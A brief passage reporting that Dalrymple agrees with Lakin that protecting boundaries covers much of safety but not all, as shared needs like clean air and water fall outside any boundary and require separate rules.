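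Dalrymple agreed with Lakin that protecting boundaries would cover much of safety but not all of it. Some things people need, such as clean air and water, aren't inside anyone's boundary, so they would require separate rules.
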